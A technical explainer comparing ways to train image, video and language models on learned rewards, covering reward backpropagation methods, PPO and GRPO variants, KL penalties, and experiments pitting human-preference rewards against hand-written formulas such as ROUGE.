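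Xu and colleagues introduced ReFL (reward feedback learning) along with their reward model. When they scored the estimate x̂₀ at each of 40 denoising steps, every image scored low for the first 15. Good images began to stand out over the next 15, but the scores could generally separate good from bad only after step 30. This makes sense because the early estimates are blurry averages of many possible images. ReFL therefore stops at a random step between 30 and 40, scores the estimate made there and sends the gradient through that step alone. Xu and colleagues alternated these updates with ordinary training on real images to slow overfitting to the reward.

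DRaFT (direct reward fine-tuning) is simpler, since it runs the sampler to the end and scores the real output. DRaFT-K sends the gradient back through only the last K steps. With K = 1, only the final step gets a gradient, as would happen in ReFL if it always stopped there. Xu and colleagues had warned against training on the last step alone because they found it very unstable, but Clark and colleagues found that it worked well and slightly outscored ReFL. The two teams used different reward models and training set-ups, so the disagreement could have several causes.

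DRaFT-LV (for "low variance") gets additional gradients from the last denoising step. It adds a little noise to the finished image, removes it with one denoising step, scores the result and adds the new gradient to the one from the original image. Doing this twice per image made training about twice as efficient as DRaFT-1. It required only roughly 10 percent more computing because generating the image had already taken 50 network calls. Clark and colleagues tried to reduce the computing further by calculating the pixel derivatives once and reusing them for the noisy copies. That version was unstable and failed to learn effectively, perhaps because the derivatives differ too much even between nearly identical images.

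Prabhudesai and colleagues' method, AlignProp, draws K at random between 0 and 50 for each update. A fixed cutoff never gives the early steps any gradient, and the researchers wanted to train those steps because early steps mostly determine what an image contains. When they switched off their trained adapters for ten steps at a time, doing so in the early steps changed the content, and doing so in the late steps changed fine detail. Even with a random cutoff, the last step gets a gradient in nearly every update and the first in almost none, and the AlignProp formula doesn't weight the steps to compensate.

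### Why a shorter gradient can work better

The full gradient can be very sensitive to how strongly each step amplifies its input, as a highly simplified sampler shows. Suppose each of 50 steps turns its input x into θ + a·x, with the same weight θ every time. The last step contributes 1 to the derivative of the output with respect to θ, the step before it contributes a, the one before that a², and so on back to the first, which contributes a⁴⁹. If a is 0.9, the total is about 10 and the early steps hardly matter. If a is 1.1, the total is over a hundred times larger, about 1,164, and all but about 16 of it comes from the first 40 steps.

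Clark and colleagues measured something similar in Stable Diffusion, where the size of the gradient grew sharply with K, the number of steps they differentiated. When they trained on an aesthetic score, performance fell as K rose past 10. They also trained each method for 10,000 updates on HPSv2, a reward model fitted to about 800,000 human choices between images.

| Steps differentiated | Average HPSv2 score |
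|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.270 |
| Last 1 | 0.347 |
| Last 5 | 0.350 |
| Last 10 | 0.343 |
| Last 30 | 0.312 |
| All 50 | 0.303 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |

The gradient's size is only part of the explanation. Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient above a set length, helped the 50-step version a great deal but didn't close the gap. The gradient's direction also changes, and beyond about 30 steps it was nearly perpendicular to the gradient from the last step alone. The simplified sampler suggests this happens because the amplified terms from early steps can outweigh all the others. The truncated gradient is biased because it leaves out real effects of the weights, but it seems far more stable.

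Surprisingly, training on one step in 50 can change the whole image, because all the steps share the same weights. When Clark and colleagues applied the DRaFT-1 adapters only at the end of sampling, the images changed little. A substantial difference required at least 10 to 20 steps with the adapters on, so what the network learned from the last step evidently carried over to earlier ones.

AlignProp also found that using the full gradient was a mistake, since it made the model produce the same image for every prompt within two passes through the training data. But a different cut worked best. After 100 passes with HPSv2 as the reward, the random cut scored 3.30, a fixed cut at 10 steps scored 3.14 and a fixed cut at one step scored 2.91, apparently on a scale ten times that of Clark and colleagues. The one-step cut was the worst of these three, although it was nearly the best in the other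 experiments. The best place to cut probably depends on details of the training set-up that neither comparison isolates.

All these scores come from the reward model that training maximized, so they measure how well the optimization worked rather than whether people prefer the images. Clark and colleagues also trained on PickScore and tested with HPSv2. The HPSv2 score rose to 0.288, but this gain was less than a quarter of the gain from training on HPSv2 directly, so some of the improvement is specific to the scorer. Human ratings also give the method some support. In tests with 500 responses each, people preferred AlignProp's image quality to ReFL's 71 percent of the time and to that of the policy gradient method DDPO 82 percent of the time. When judging how well the image matched the prompt, they preferred AlignProp 65 percent of the time over ReFL and 64 percent over DDPO.

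Users can also adjust the strength and mixture of the rewards without retraining. Multiplying the adapters by a number below 1 moves the model back towards its original behavior, and adding together adapters trained on different rewards blends their effects.

### Targets that have no derivative

Clark and colleagues challenged the impression that reward backpropagation works only for targets that are already smooth functions. Their example was training a model to produce images that compress well as JPEG files, a task that had been used to showcase reinforcement learning. The natural reward is the size of the compressed file, but JPEG saves space partly by rounding numbers, so this reward changes in steps and gives no useful derivative.

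They rewrote the compression c and the decompression d in a differentiable form, fixed the compression ratio at four to one and used the reward

r(x₀) = −‖x₀ − d(c(x₀))‖².

An image that compresses easily is almost unchanged after decompression and scores close to zero, while a complicated one loses detail and scores lower. Training produced pictures with plain backgrounds and simple shapes. Reversing the reward's sign filled them with fine texture, and an octopus in one over-trained example had more than eight arms. The rewritten reward is a different proxy from file size, because it measures how much damage a fixed amount of compression does rather than how much space an image needs. The two should usually go together.

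Many tests don't need rewriting because a neural network already performs them. Clark and colleagues maximized an object detector's score for "strawberry" to get strawberries into a bowl of fruit. AlignProp used a detector to remove books from images, with one minus the detector's confidence as the reward.

A rewrite is possible only if someone knows the function and can express it in differentiable operations. That rules out rewriting a closed program, a laboratory measurement or a person's opinion. The alternative is a learned surrogate, a network trained to predict the target's value from examples. For JPEG compression, Prabhudesai and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a network that relates images to text, to predict the compression reward and then backpropagated through it. A reward model fitted to human choices is also a learned surrogate.

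A surrogate can predict values well and still have useless derivatives. Suppose the true reward is x and the surrogate computes x + 0.01·sin(1000x). Its value is never off by more than 0.01, but its derivative, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign almost half the time. Real reward models are not built like this, but the usual training loss depends only on their scores, so it doesn't directly rule out such ripples. The strongest objection to the claim that reinforcement learning throws information away is that the information in a derivative may be wrong.

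Clark and colleagues also trained a second network to predict the final reward from a partly denoised image and used its derivative to improve each sampling step, a method called deterministic policy gradient. This did better than differentiating through all 50 steps but worse than the truncated versions. The second network's predictions were poor for the noisiest steps, where ReFL also has trouble.

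### From images to video

The argument from information is stronger for video, because a clip contains many images. The reward model therefore supplies many more derivatives, while a policy gradient method still gets one score per clip. Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues (2024) used this idea in VADER, the method they introduced in *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients*. They trained video models with VADER and with DDPO at several resolutions and compared the rewards after 100 updates. VADER's lead grew with resolution. A hundred updates is a short run for a method that learns slowly, so this is evidence about early progress, not about how well each method would eventually do.

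Memory use grows with the number of frames, so VADER saves memory by sending the gradient through a single denoising step. It also decodes only a random sample of the frames into pixels and scores those. With these methods and the memory-saving ones from image models, training can run on one GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Sampling frames works when the reward scores each image separately, as HPSv2 and PickScore do. Such a reward could give full marks to a clip in which nothing moves. The team didn't see this happen, which they credited to the video model's original training. For qualities that depend on time, they used networks that process many frames together. One was V-JEPA, which learns to predict missing parts of a video. Using its prediction error as a penalty for incoherent motion helped a model that normally makes short clips produce clips three times as long in which a teddy bear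 kept its shape.

Another reward was the probability that an action classifier assigned to the action in the prompt. VADER raised it from 0.14 to 0.79, while DDPO reached 0.21. Such a gain can come from changes that have little to do with the action. The classifier had often confused the original clips for "a person eating donuts" with baking cookies. After training, the donuts had bright colors and sprinkles, which made the clips easier to classify.

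In a human test with 100 responses per question, people preferred VADER's videos to those of the model before fine-tuning 79 percent of the time for quality and 61 percent of the time for how well they matched the prompt. The test shows that the reward gradients helped, but not whether people would prefer the results to those of reinforcement learning.

### Reward gradients in ByteDance's video models

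The Chinese company ByteDance has used this approach to train a commercial video generator, Seedance 1.0. Its technical report, *Seedance 1.0* (2025), describes three reward models. One covers basic qualities such as stable shapes and a match to the prompt, one covers motion, and one rates the beauty of individual key frames. During training, the system predicts the clean video directly from a partly denoised one, at a point where the reward models can judge the prediction adequately, and maximizes their combined score. This resembles ReFL, which also avoids early steps because their scores mean little. The developers also alternated between training the generator and updating the reward models over several rounds, which they found more stable than updating the reward models continuously.

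The Seedance team had tried the main alternatives: GRPO, the older policy gradient algorithm PPO, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. *Seedance 1.0* calls direct reward maximization the most efficient and effective of the four, but gives no supporting figures. The model led two public video leaderboards in June 2025, but its data and architecture also differed from those of its competitors, so the ranking can't show how much the reward gradients contributed. The team's comparison of the four methods is still some evidence, because a company with the resources to use any of them had a commercial reason to pick the best one.

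The same system uses other objectives for some components. The developers trained its decoder with pixel error, LPIPS and an adversarial loss, because the decoder's correct output is known. They used DPO to train a language model that rewrites users' prompts. For the refiner, a second diffusion model that raises the resolution, they applied reward gradients to a version already compressed to run in a few steps. Having fewer steps shortens the chain to differentiate through, which eases the problem that truncation was meant to solve.

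A later ByteDance project used a different judge with the same optimizer. In *RewardDance*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave a vision-language model two images and asked whether the second was better. The reward is the probability of the answer "yes", which is differentiable because the system reads the probability directly instead of sampling a word. They also trained the model to give reasons, but for optimization they had it answer first, for speed. This also avoids a break in the gradient, because if the reasons came first, part of the image's influence on the answer would pass through sampled text. The comparison image is the best of several that the generator made before this stage of training. A strong comparison image is useful because a probability already close to 1 has a derivative close to zero.

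Wu and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, although the optimizer is ReFL. ByteDance's reports likewise call reward maximization reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), so readers can't tell from the label whether a system uses derivatives. This makes the successors to Seedance 1.0 harder to classify. *Seedance 1.5 pro* (2025), which covers a model that generates sound and video together, describes RLHF with reward models for motion, appearance and audio. It names no optimizer, and cites *RewardDance* alongside two papers on GRPO. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) describes a more direct use of human judgment, in which evaluators tried to tell generated clips from real ones and the developers used the results to tune the model's aesthetics.

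## The case for optimizing a learned reward with reinforcement learning

Testers of Seedance 2.0 could tell whether a clip looked real, but they could not say how each pixel should change. Reinforcement learning can train on such judgments directly because it treats the judge as a black box, using only the score given to each output. That score may come from a reward model, a person, an object detector or a test that a program passes or fails.

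This more general method is less precise. In the one-weight example, it took about 20 scored samples to match one derivative. But the judge doesn't have to be differentiable, and training doesn't depend on derivatives that may be wrong even when the scores are right.

### Training a language model on comparisons

The best-known version of the method is the one OpenAI used to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows users' instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the process, which OpenAI adapted from earlier work on summarization:

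1. Contractors write examples of good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts for this.
2. The model gives several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the contractors rank them.
3. Researchers fit a reward model to the rankings.
4. The language model answers prompts from a further set of about 31,000, which needs no human labels.
5. The reward model gives each complete answer one score.
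6. An update makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and training returns to step 4.

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons. Each contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. But many of these pairs share an answer, and when the team shuffled them together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together prevented the overfitting. The team also shifted the scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, since the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point arbitrary.

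From step 4 onwards, the reward model replaces the human judges. Lambert compares it to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, such as the rules of a game, except that researchers have to train it on human preferences. It is an imperfect replacement, partly because people disagree, and OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time. Researchers can repeat the whole cycle with new comparisons of the improved model's answers, although most of OpenAI's comparisons used answers from models trained only by imitation.

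### From a score to an update

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, written π(y | x), is the product of these. Its logarithm is a sum, and backpropagation can compute the derivative of that sum with respect to the weights. The policy gradient is then the score-function estimator from the earlier example, with a baseline b:

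gradient = average of (r(x, y) − b(x)) · ∇ log π(y | x).

The reward r appears only as a number. The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. The update makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Generating answers is slow, so engineers want to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the answers come from an outdated version of the model, and further updates can go badly wrong. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced PPO to deal with this. It uses the ratio ρ between an action's probability under the current model and its probability under the model that generated it. With A as the advantage, PPO maximizes the average of

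min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A).

The clip function limits the probability ratio ρ to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of an action with a positive advantage by more than 20 percent does not increase the objective further. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms preserves the correction when ρ has moved in the wrong direction.

Schulman and colleagues compared several limits on policy updates across seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. Clipping averaged 0.82. The best alternative, a penalty on how far each update moved the policy, averaged 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because the policy did far worse than random on one task.

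PPO usually gets its baseline from a value function, a second network that predicts how much reward to expect. For a large language model, that can mean training another model of similar size. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a variant of PPO that needs less memory. As Lambert explains, GRPO does without the value function and usually samples far more answers per prompt. The advantage of each answer in a group is

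A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose a reward model gives four answers scores of 2.0, 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.68. The table also shows made-up probability ratios after a few updates, with ε = 0.2.

| Score | Advantage | Ratio so far | Term in the objective | What the next update does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.47 | 1.3 | 1.77 (clipped) | Nothing, since the limit has been reached |
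| 1.2 | 0.29 | 1.1 | 0.32 | Makes the answer more likely |
| 0.6 | −0.59 | 1.3 | −0.77 | Makes the answer less likely |
| 0.2 | −1.18 | 0.7 | −0.94 (clipped) | Nothing, since the limit has been reached |

The table simplifies by giving each answer one ratio. The full objective, which *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026) uses to train a language model on the game of Go, gives each token its own ratio but applies the answer's advantage to all of its tokens. A good sentence in a bad answer therefore becomes less likely along with the rest.

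Dividing by the standard deviation conveniently makes the update independent of the reward's scale, but it also means GRPO can amplify tiny differences that may be noise. Scores of 1.010, 1.002, 0.996 and 0.992 would produce the same four advantages, even though the gap between best and worst corresponds to a preference of barely more than 50 percent under the Bradley-Terry formula. If all four scores are equal, the group provides no signal.

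### What the KL penalty changes

Clipping limits how far the model moves in each round, but many rounds can still take it a long way from where it started. The reward model has seen few outputs from there, so its scores may be badly wrong. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward and maximized the average of

r(x, y) − β · ln(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)),

where π_start is the model after imitation training. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the starting model. An answer that has become four times as likely incurs a penalty of 1.39β. (The KL penalty that Schulman and colleagues tested is different, because it measures distance from the previous round's model.)

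The penalty changes which model is best, not just how quickly training gets there. Without it, the ideal model always gives the highest-scoring answer. With it, the ideal probability of each answer is proportional to

π_start(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

A small β turns a moderate preference between two answers into a near-certainty. Suppose the answers score 2.0 and 0.5 and were equally likely at the start. With β = 1, when the ideal model gives one of the two, it gives the higher-scoring one 82 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same share of people would prefer that answer, so the model reproduces the spread of opinion. With β = 0.5 the figure is 95 percent, and with β = 0.1 the odds are over three million to one.

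The penalty depends only on how much the model has changed, so it also discourages useful changes. It doesn't fully protect the model's other skills. OpenAI's model got worse on some public language tests, and the team mixed ordinary language-model training into the updates to fix this.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Policy gradients need the probability of each output. A language model provides this directly, but the probability of a finished image from a diffusion model is impractical to compute because many denoising paths can lead to the same image. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) gets around this with denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), which treats each denoising step as a separate decision. At each step, the model chooses the next, slightly cleaner image based on the prompt, the step number and the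 current partly denoised image. Only the finished image gets a reward.

DDPO uses a sampler that adds a little fresh noise at each step:

next image = μ + σε.

The network computes the mean μ, σ is fixed in advance and ε is random, so the next image follows a normal distribution whose density is easy to compute. The derivative of the log-density with respect to μ is ε/σ. The update moves each step's mean towards the noise the sampler drew if the finished picture scores above the baseline, and away from it if the picture scores below. This repeats the earlier one-weight example for every value in the image at every step. Each term involves only one step, so training doesn't need to send a gradient through the whole chain.

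The main alternative to DDPO, reward-weighted regression, trains the model on its own images and gives the high-scoring ones more weight. DDPO did better on all three tasks: making JPEG files small, making them large, and raising an aesthetic score fitted to 176,000 human ratings. DDPO could use the actual file size as the reward, while reward backpropagation required a differentiable version of it.

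Black and colleagues also used a reward based on text. A vision-language model, LLaVA, described each picture, and the reward measured how similar the description was to the prompt. Training made images of animals "riding a bike" or "playing chess" match their prompts much better, and the improvement carried over to new animals and a new activity, taking an exam. The pictures also became more cartoon-like, although the reward contained no explicit term for style. Black and colleagues suggested that such scenes are more often cartoons in the original training data, or that LLaVA recognises simple cartoons more easily.

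The original model never produced a successful picture for one of the prompts, a dolphin riding a bike, so training on its samples for that prompt alone would probably have provided no useful signal. The model improved on this prompt only because it learned from other prompts at the same time.

### Adding randomness to flow models

Many newer image and video generators are flow matching models, which learn a velocity that carries random noise towards a finished image. Their usual sampler adds no noise along the way, so the same starting noise always leads to the same image, and the steps include no random choices for reinforcement learning to reinforce. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) solved this by adding noise to each step and adjusting the velocity to compensate.

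Let t be the noise level, from 1 for pure noise to 0 for a finished image. If h is the step size and v the model's velocity, the new step is

x_(t−h) = x_t − [v + (σ²/2t)(x_t + (1 − t)v)]h + σ√h · ε.

The expression x_t + (1 − t)v is the model's estimate of the noise in the current image. Each step therefore removes slightly more of the old noise to offset the new noise it adds. In the limit of small steps, this leaves the distribution of images at every noise level unchanged. Each step again follows a normal distribution, so GRPO can compute the probability ratios it needs. The KL penalty becomes a weighted squared difference between the velocities of the trained and starting models.

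Liu and colleagues found that too little noise slowed learning, while too much ruined the images and made the rewards fall to zero. They also found that training with 10 denoising steps, instead of the 40 the model uses to generate images for users, was over four times faster and didn't reduce the final reward.

Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval, a benchmark that uses an object detector to check the number, color and position of objects. For counting, the reward is 1 minus the relative error, so a picture with three giraffes when the prompt asked for four scores 0.75. Removing the KL penalty left GenEval accuracy unchanged but made images for other prompts worse.

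| Model | GenEval accuracy | DeQA (image quality) | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| Trained without a KL penalty | 95% | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 95% | 4.01 | 1.03 |

The 95 percent comes from the same checker that provided the reward, so part of the gain could be specific to that checker. But some of the skill transferred. Training on pictures of two to four objects raised accuracy on prompts for five or six from 13 to 48 percent. On a different benchmark, the score for placing objects correctly rose from 0.285 to 0.545, while the score for texture fell slightly.

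*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar method to diffusion and flow models, for images and video. The researchers found that the KL penalty made little difference to performance and left it out. This seems to contradict *Flow-GRPO*, but the kind of reward may explain part of the difference. When Liu and colleagues trained on the preference model PickScore without a penalty, image quality scores did not fall either. But the pictures became less varied, with different starting noise producing nearly identical results, and average quality scores don't detect that.

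Combining rewards can also limit the damage from any one of them. Xue and colleagues got unnatural, "oily" pictures when they used the preference model HPS-v2.1 as the only reward. This training also lowered the image model FLUX's GenEval score from 0.659 to 0.561, but adding a reward for matching the prompt raised it to 0.687. They computed a separate advantage for each reward and added the advantages together, so that the reward with the largest numbers wouldn't dominate.

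The same experiments offer some evidence that ignoring the reward's derivatives need not lower the final reward much. Training Stable Diffusion 1.4 on HPS-v2.1 raised the model's HPS score from 0.239 to 0.365 with DanceGRPO, 0.357 with ReFL, which uses those derivatives, and 0.297 with DDPO. Xue and colleagues ran this comparison to support DanceGRPO, their own method, and a higher HPS score doesn't prove that people prefer the pictures.

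A remaining weakness is that every denoising step gets the same credit for the final score. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* covers several attempts to fix this. DenseGRPO estimates the finished image after each step and rewards the step for the change in score. TreeGRPO splits one partly denoised image into several continuations, so that differences in their scores reflect only what happened after the split. This made training 2.4 times faster. Another method, Euphonium, adds the gradient of a reward model to the sampler's updates and then trains with GRPO. It learns faster but can no longer treat the reward model as a black box.

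### Rewards for a whole batch

A black-box reward can also measure something that no single output has, such as variety. In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) wanted Stable Diffusion 2 to show people with a wider range of skin tones. A single portrait of a light-skinned dentist is unobjectionable, but it is a problem if nearly every dentist the model generates is light-skinned.

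For each prompt, the model generated 16 images, and a classifier sorted them into four skin-tone categories. The reward was the negative of a measure called statistical parity:

√(sum over categories of (share of images − ¼)²).

A batch with four images in each category gets 0. A 10–4–1–1 split gets 0.46, and 16 images in one category get 0.87. Even a model equally likely to produce each category would usually get a value above 0, because chance alone typically gives about 0.2 for 16 images.

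All 16 images for a prompt share one reward, so if GRPO compared them only with one another, every advantage would be zero. Zhang and colleagues instead normalized rewards over a training batch with 128 prompts, so the images for one prompt gained or lost probability depending on how their variety compared with that of the other prompts' images. On prompts for portraits of people in 100 occupations, statistical parity fell from 0.556 to 0.453, which was an improvement but still far from even.

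A designer could train on this goal without reinforcement learning by replacing the counts with the classifier's probabilities, which would make the measure differentiable. But the policy gradient could use the counts unchanged, and the team combined them with two other rewards, ImageReward and an object detector's average confidence that the requested objects were present.

| Reward used in training | ImageReward | Object detection | Statistical parity (lower is better) |
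|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.273 | 0.098 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.783 | 0.114 | 0.659 |
| Object detection | 0.304 | 0.226 | 0.575 |
| Skin-tone variety | 0.093 | 0.076 | 0.479 |
| All three | 0.701 | 0.182 | 0.499 |

Training on human preference alone made the skin tones less varied, and training on variety alone lowered the preference score. The model trained on both kept most of the gains in preference and variety. In this case, being able to add a reward for a neglected quality made a measurable difference.

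The reward model is mainly a way to extend a limited number of human judgments to many more images. People could score the images themselves, but each round of this training used 2,048 images, which would take one person about 1.7 hours to rate at three seconds each.

### How current systems mix rewards

Recent systems use learned rewards alongside outcomes that a program can check. A prominent example is R1, the January 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), a survey, describes how DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, with GRPO and no learned reward. Rules checked whether the final answer was right, code ran correctly and the output had the required format. The company's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a similar checker for evaluating the model. The checker reads the final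 answer from a marked box and compares it with the correct one, using algebra software where necessary.

R1-Zero learned to reason, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. For the full R1, DeepSeek alternated supervised training with reinforcement learning. One reinforcement learning stage used only rule-based rewards, including a new one for keeping to a single language. A later stage added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety, while rules still scored the reasoning tasks. The survey suggests that this order protected reasoning skills while they were fragile, and introduced the less reliable reward only once they were secure.

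Written criteria fall between a fixed rule and a learned preference. A language model can check an answer against a list of requirements, and the reward can be the share it meets. Black and colleagues suggested something close to this for images, in which a language model writes questions about the prompt, a vision model answers them, and the language model grades the answers. Reinforcement learning needs only the resulting grade, so a designer can change the criteria without fitting a new reward model.

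*TeleBoost* (2026) describes a similar order for training a video generator, in three stages. Supervised training first makes the model stable and controllable. GRPO then improves qualities that automatic scorers can measure, such as image quality and smooth motion. Training on human preferences comes last, to improve overall impressions that are hard to express as a reward. The team warns that pursuing every goal at once often leads to instability or reward exploitation.

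A single number per video was too crude, so the team also modified GRPO to spread the score over regions and moments of the clip. That way, a briefly deformed hand doesn't count against the whole video. Another change gives less weight to prompts on which the scorers seem unreliable. A third adjusts the rewards as the generator improves, since a scorer that rates every clip highly no longer helps to choose between them. For the final stage, the team uses DPO instead.

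## Whether people can write down what they can recognise

A hand-designed loss needs someone who can write a formula for quality, while a learned reward only needs people who can recognise it. Researchers have compared the two in robotics, summarization and image restoration. In each of the three experiments below, they changed the score but kept the method of training or selection largely the same, so the results mainly show the effect of where the score came from, not of whether training used its derivative.

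### The backflip

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train agents on goals that people could recognise but couldn't program or demonstrate. One example was a backflip by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

Hopper began by moving at random. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The team fitted a reward model to these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, treating a clip's score as the sum of its moments' scores. They assumed a 10 percent chance that the person answered at random, because people make mistakes even on easy comparisons. The team used reinforcement learning to train Hopper on the reward model, and the person kept comparing new clips as Hopper improved. After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an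 hour, Hopper could flip, land upright and repeat. By then it had about 70 hours of simulated experience, far more than anyone could have rated directly.

The comparison with a hand-written reward comes from the accompanying blog post, OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The team spent two hours writing this formula:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 · height + 0.1 · joint power + 0.05 · backward speed).

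Joint power is each joint's motor command times its speed, summed over the three joints. Hopper earns most of its reward by spinning backwards, and a little more for doing so high in the air. The formula has no term for landing, so landing matters only because a robot that has fallen over can't easily keep spinning. Training on this formula produced backflips, but OpenAI described them as "a lot less elegant" than those trained on human comparisons.

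The example is vivid, but the experiment is weak. The people who judged the elegance had also invented the method and supplied the comparisons, and they tried only one formula. With another day of work, they might have added terms for a smooth takeoff and a clean landing. The formula also shows that someone can write down roughly what a backflip is, though the team's two hours weren't enough to capture what made one backflip look better than another.

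Christiano and colleagues got firmer evidence from eight standard robotics tasks. They hid each task's existing reward during training and used it afterwards to measure the result. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. On one task, a four-legged robot called Ant, human choices worked better than simulated choices that followed the true reward exactly. The team had asked raters to favor clips in which the robot stood upright. The official reward also included a bonus for this, but that simple hand-written bonus helped less. Human choices worked less well than the true reward in the video game Q*bert, where the agent trained on them never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing.

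Learning the reward still takes design, because people have to give the reward model the information it needs to recognise what they can recognise at once. *Preference Transformer* (2023) tried to teach a robot called Hopper a double backflip. The reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned, and a reward model that scores each moment separately can't track this. Hopper failed to learn the trick from such a model, but learned it from one that took the preceding movements into account and was trained on 300 human comparisons.

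### Choosing summaries by ROUGE or by a learned reward

Summarization researchers have long used a formula called ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Suppose the human summary is "My dog ate my homework and my teacher does not believe me." The sentence "My teacher ate my homework and my dog does not believe me" contains the same words and 9 of the same 11 two-word phrases. "A pet destroyed the assignment, but the instructor thinks this is a lie" is accurate but shares no words with the human summary.

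Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, compared ROUGE with reward models trained on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. A language model trained to imitate human summaries wrote up to 2,048 candidates for each post. The team picked the candidate that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models, then asked people to judge the chosen summaries. Picking the best of more candidates optimizes the score harder without changing the language model, so differences in how well reinforcement learning worked couldn't affect the comparison.

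When ROUGE was used to choose among candidate summaries, quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, than with any of the reward models. It then fell much faster as more candidates were added. ROUGE did worse despite the advantage of being computed from a human summary of the same post, while the reward models scored each candidate from the post alone.

Part of the reason is that ROUGE becomes less informative as summaries improve. It matched people's preferences about 57 percent of the time on pairs from models trained by imitation, but only about 50 percent of the time, the same as chance, on pairs from a model trained on human feedback. The reward models still matched people's preferences 62 percent of the time on those better summaries. The larger reward model also passed the test in the homework example. In 97 percent of cases, it scored the original summary higher than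 a version in which the team had swapped people's roles.

A formula that measures resemblance to a reference also can't reward a summary for being better than the reference. This mattered for a widely used set of news articles, where people rated the first three sentences of an article at 6.23 out of 7 and the official reference summary at 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues looked at 20 cases in which people strongly preferred the opening sentences. In 13, the reference left out a key point, and in 10 it included information that wasn't in the article. The references probably came from highlights on news sites, written for readers who had already seen the headline.

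The learned rewards also had flaws, including a bias towards longer summaries. For posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice, the smaller reward model usually scored a summary higher when the team added "What should I do?" to the end. Optimizing very strongly for a learned reward also eventually made summaries worse.

The experiment supports learned rewards over ROUGE, but it doesn't show that nobody could write a good formula for summaries. The raters also seem to have come from the same workforce that supplied the training comparisons, so the reward models had learned the tastes of the people who judged them. But Stiennon and colleagues cite earlier work by another team, who found that a reward fitted to ratings of 2,500 news summaries also led to better summaries than ROUGE did. That team trained the summarizer on each score instead of only using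 the scores to select from its outputs.

### Image measures as training targets

In image restoration, the reference is usually the original image. In *Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2020) trained networks on 11 measures of similarity to the original and then asked people which results looked better. The measures ranged from mean absolute error, the average size of the pixel differences, to LPIPS and DISTS, which compare features from a trained classifier. The same four researchers had developed DISTS, which tolerates changes such as swapping one patch of grass for another.

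They trained a network with each measure for each of four tasks, 44 in all. They trained each one first on mean absolute error and then on its assigned measure, so the experiment tested whether a more elaborate measure could improve on the simplest one. Twenty-five people aged 18 to 22 compared the results on 20 photographs. They saw the original between two restorations, could zoom in, and could take as long as they liked to choose. At least five people judged each of the 4,400 pairs.

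| Task | Best training measures, according to people | Typical faults with other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Removing noise | Mean absolute error and MS-SSIM | LPIPS and DISTS sometimes kept noise as if it were texture |
| Removing blur | DISTS and LPIPS | Mean absolute error and MS-SSIM left the image blurred |
| Super-resolution | DISTS, then LPIPS | Mean absolute error and MS-SSIM left the image somewhat blurred |
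| Compression | DISTS and LPIPS | Most measures lost fine detail such as grass |

MS-SSIM, which applies SSIM at several scales, predicts people's quality ratings far better than mean absolute error does, yet training on it brought no statistically significant improvement on any of the four tasks. VSI had the highest correlation with human ratings in one standard test set (0.89), but networks trained on it produced ripples around edges. LPIPS had one of the lowest correlations in that test set (0.67) but was among the best training targets. The standard test sets mostly contain familiar damage such as noise and compression, whereas training can produce kinds of damage that nobody thought to include.

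Some measures that had learned more from people did worse as targets. Before training any networks, Ding and colleagues had screened 17 measures by adjusting the pixels of a damaged image to improve each measure's score. The score always improved, but with many measures the picture ended up looking worse. They left out PieAPP, a network trained on human judgments, which discards information that matters for quality. Although PieAPP was a poor guide for producing good images, it was fairly good at recognising them. On the deblurred photographs from the main experiment, its agreement score with people's choices was 73 percent, compared with 57 percent for MS-SSIM.

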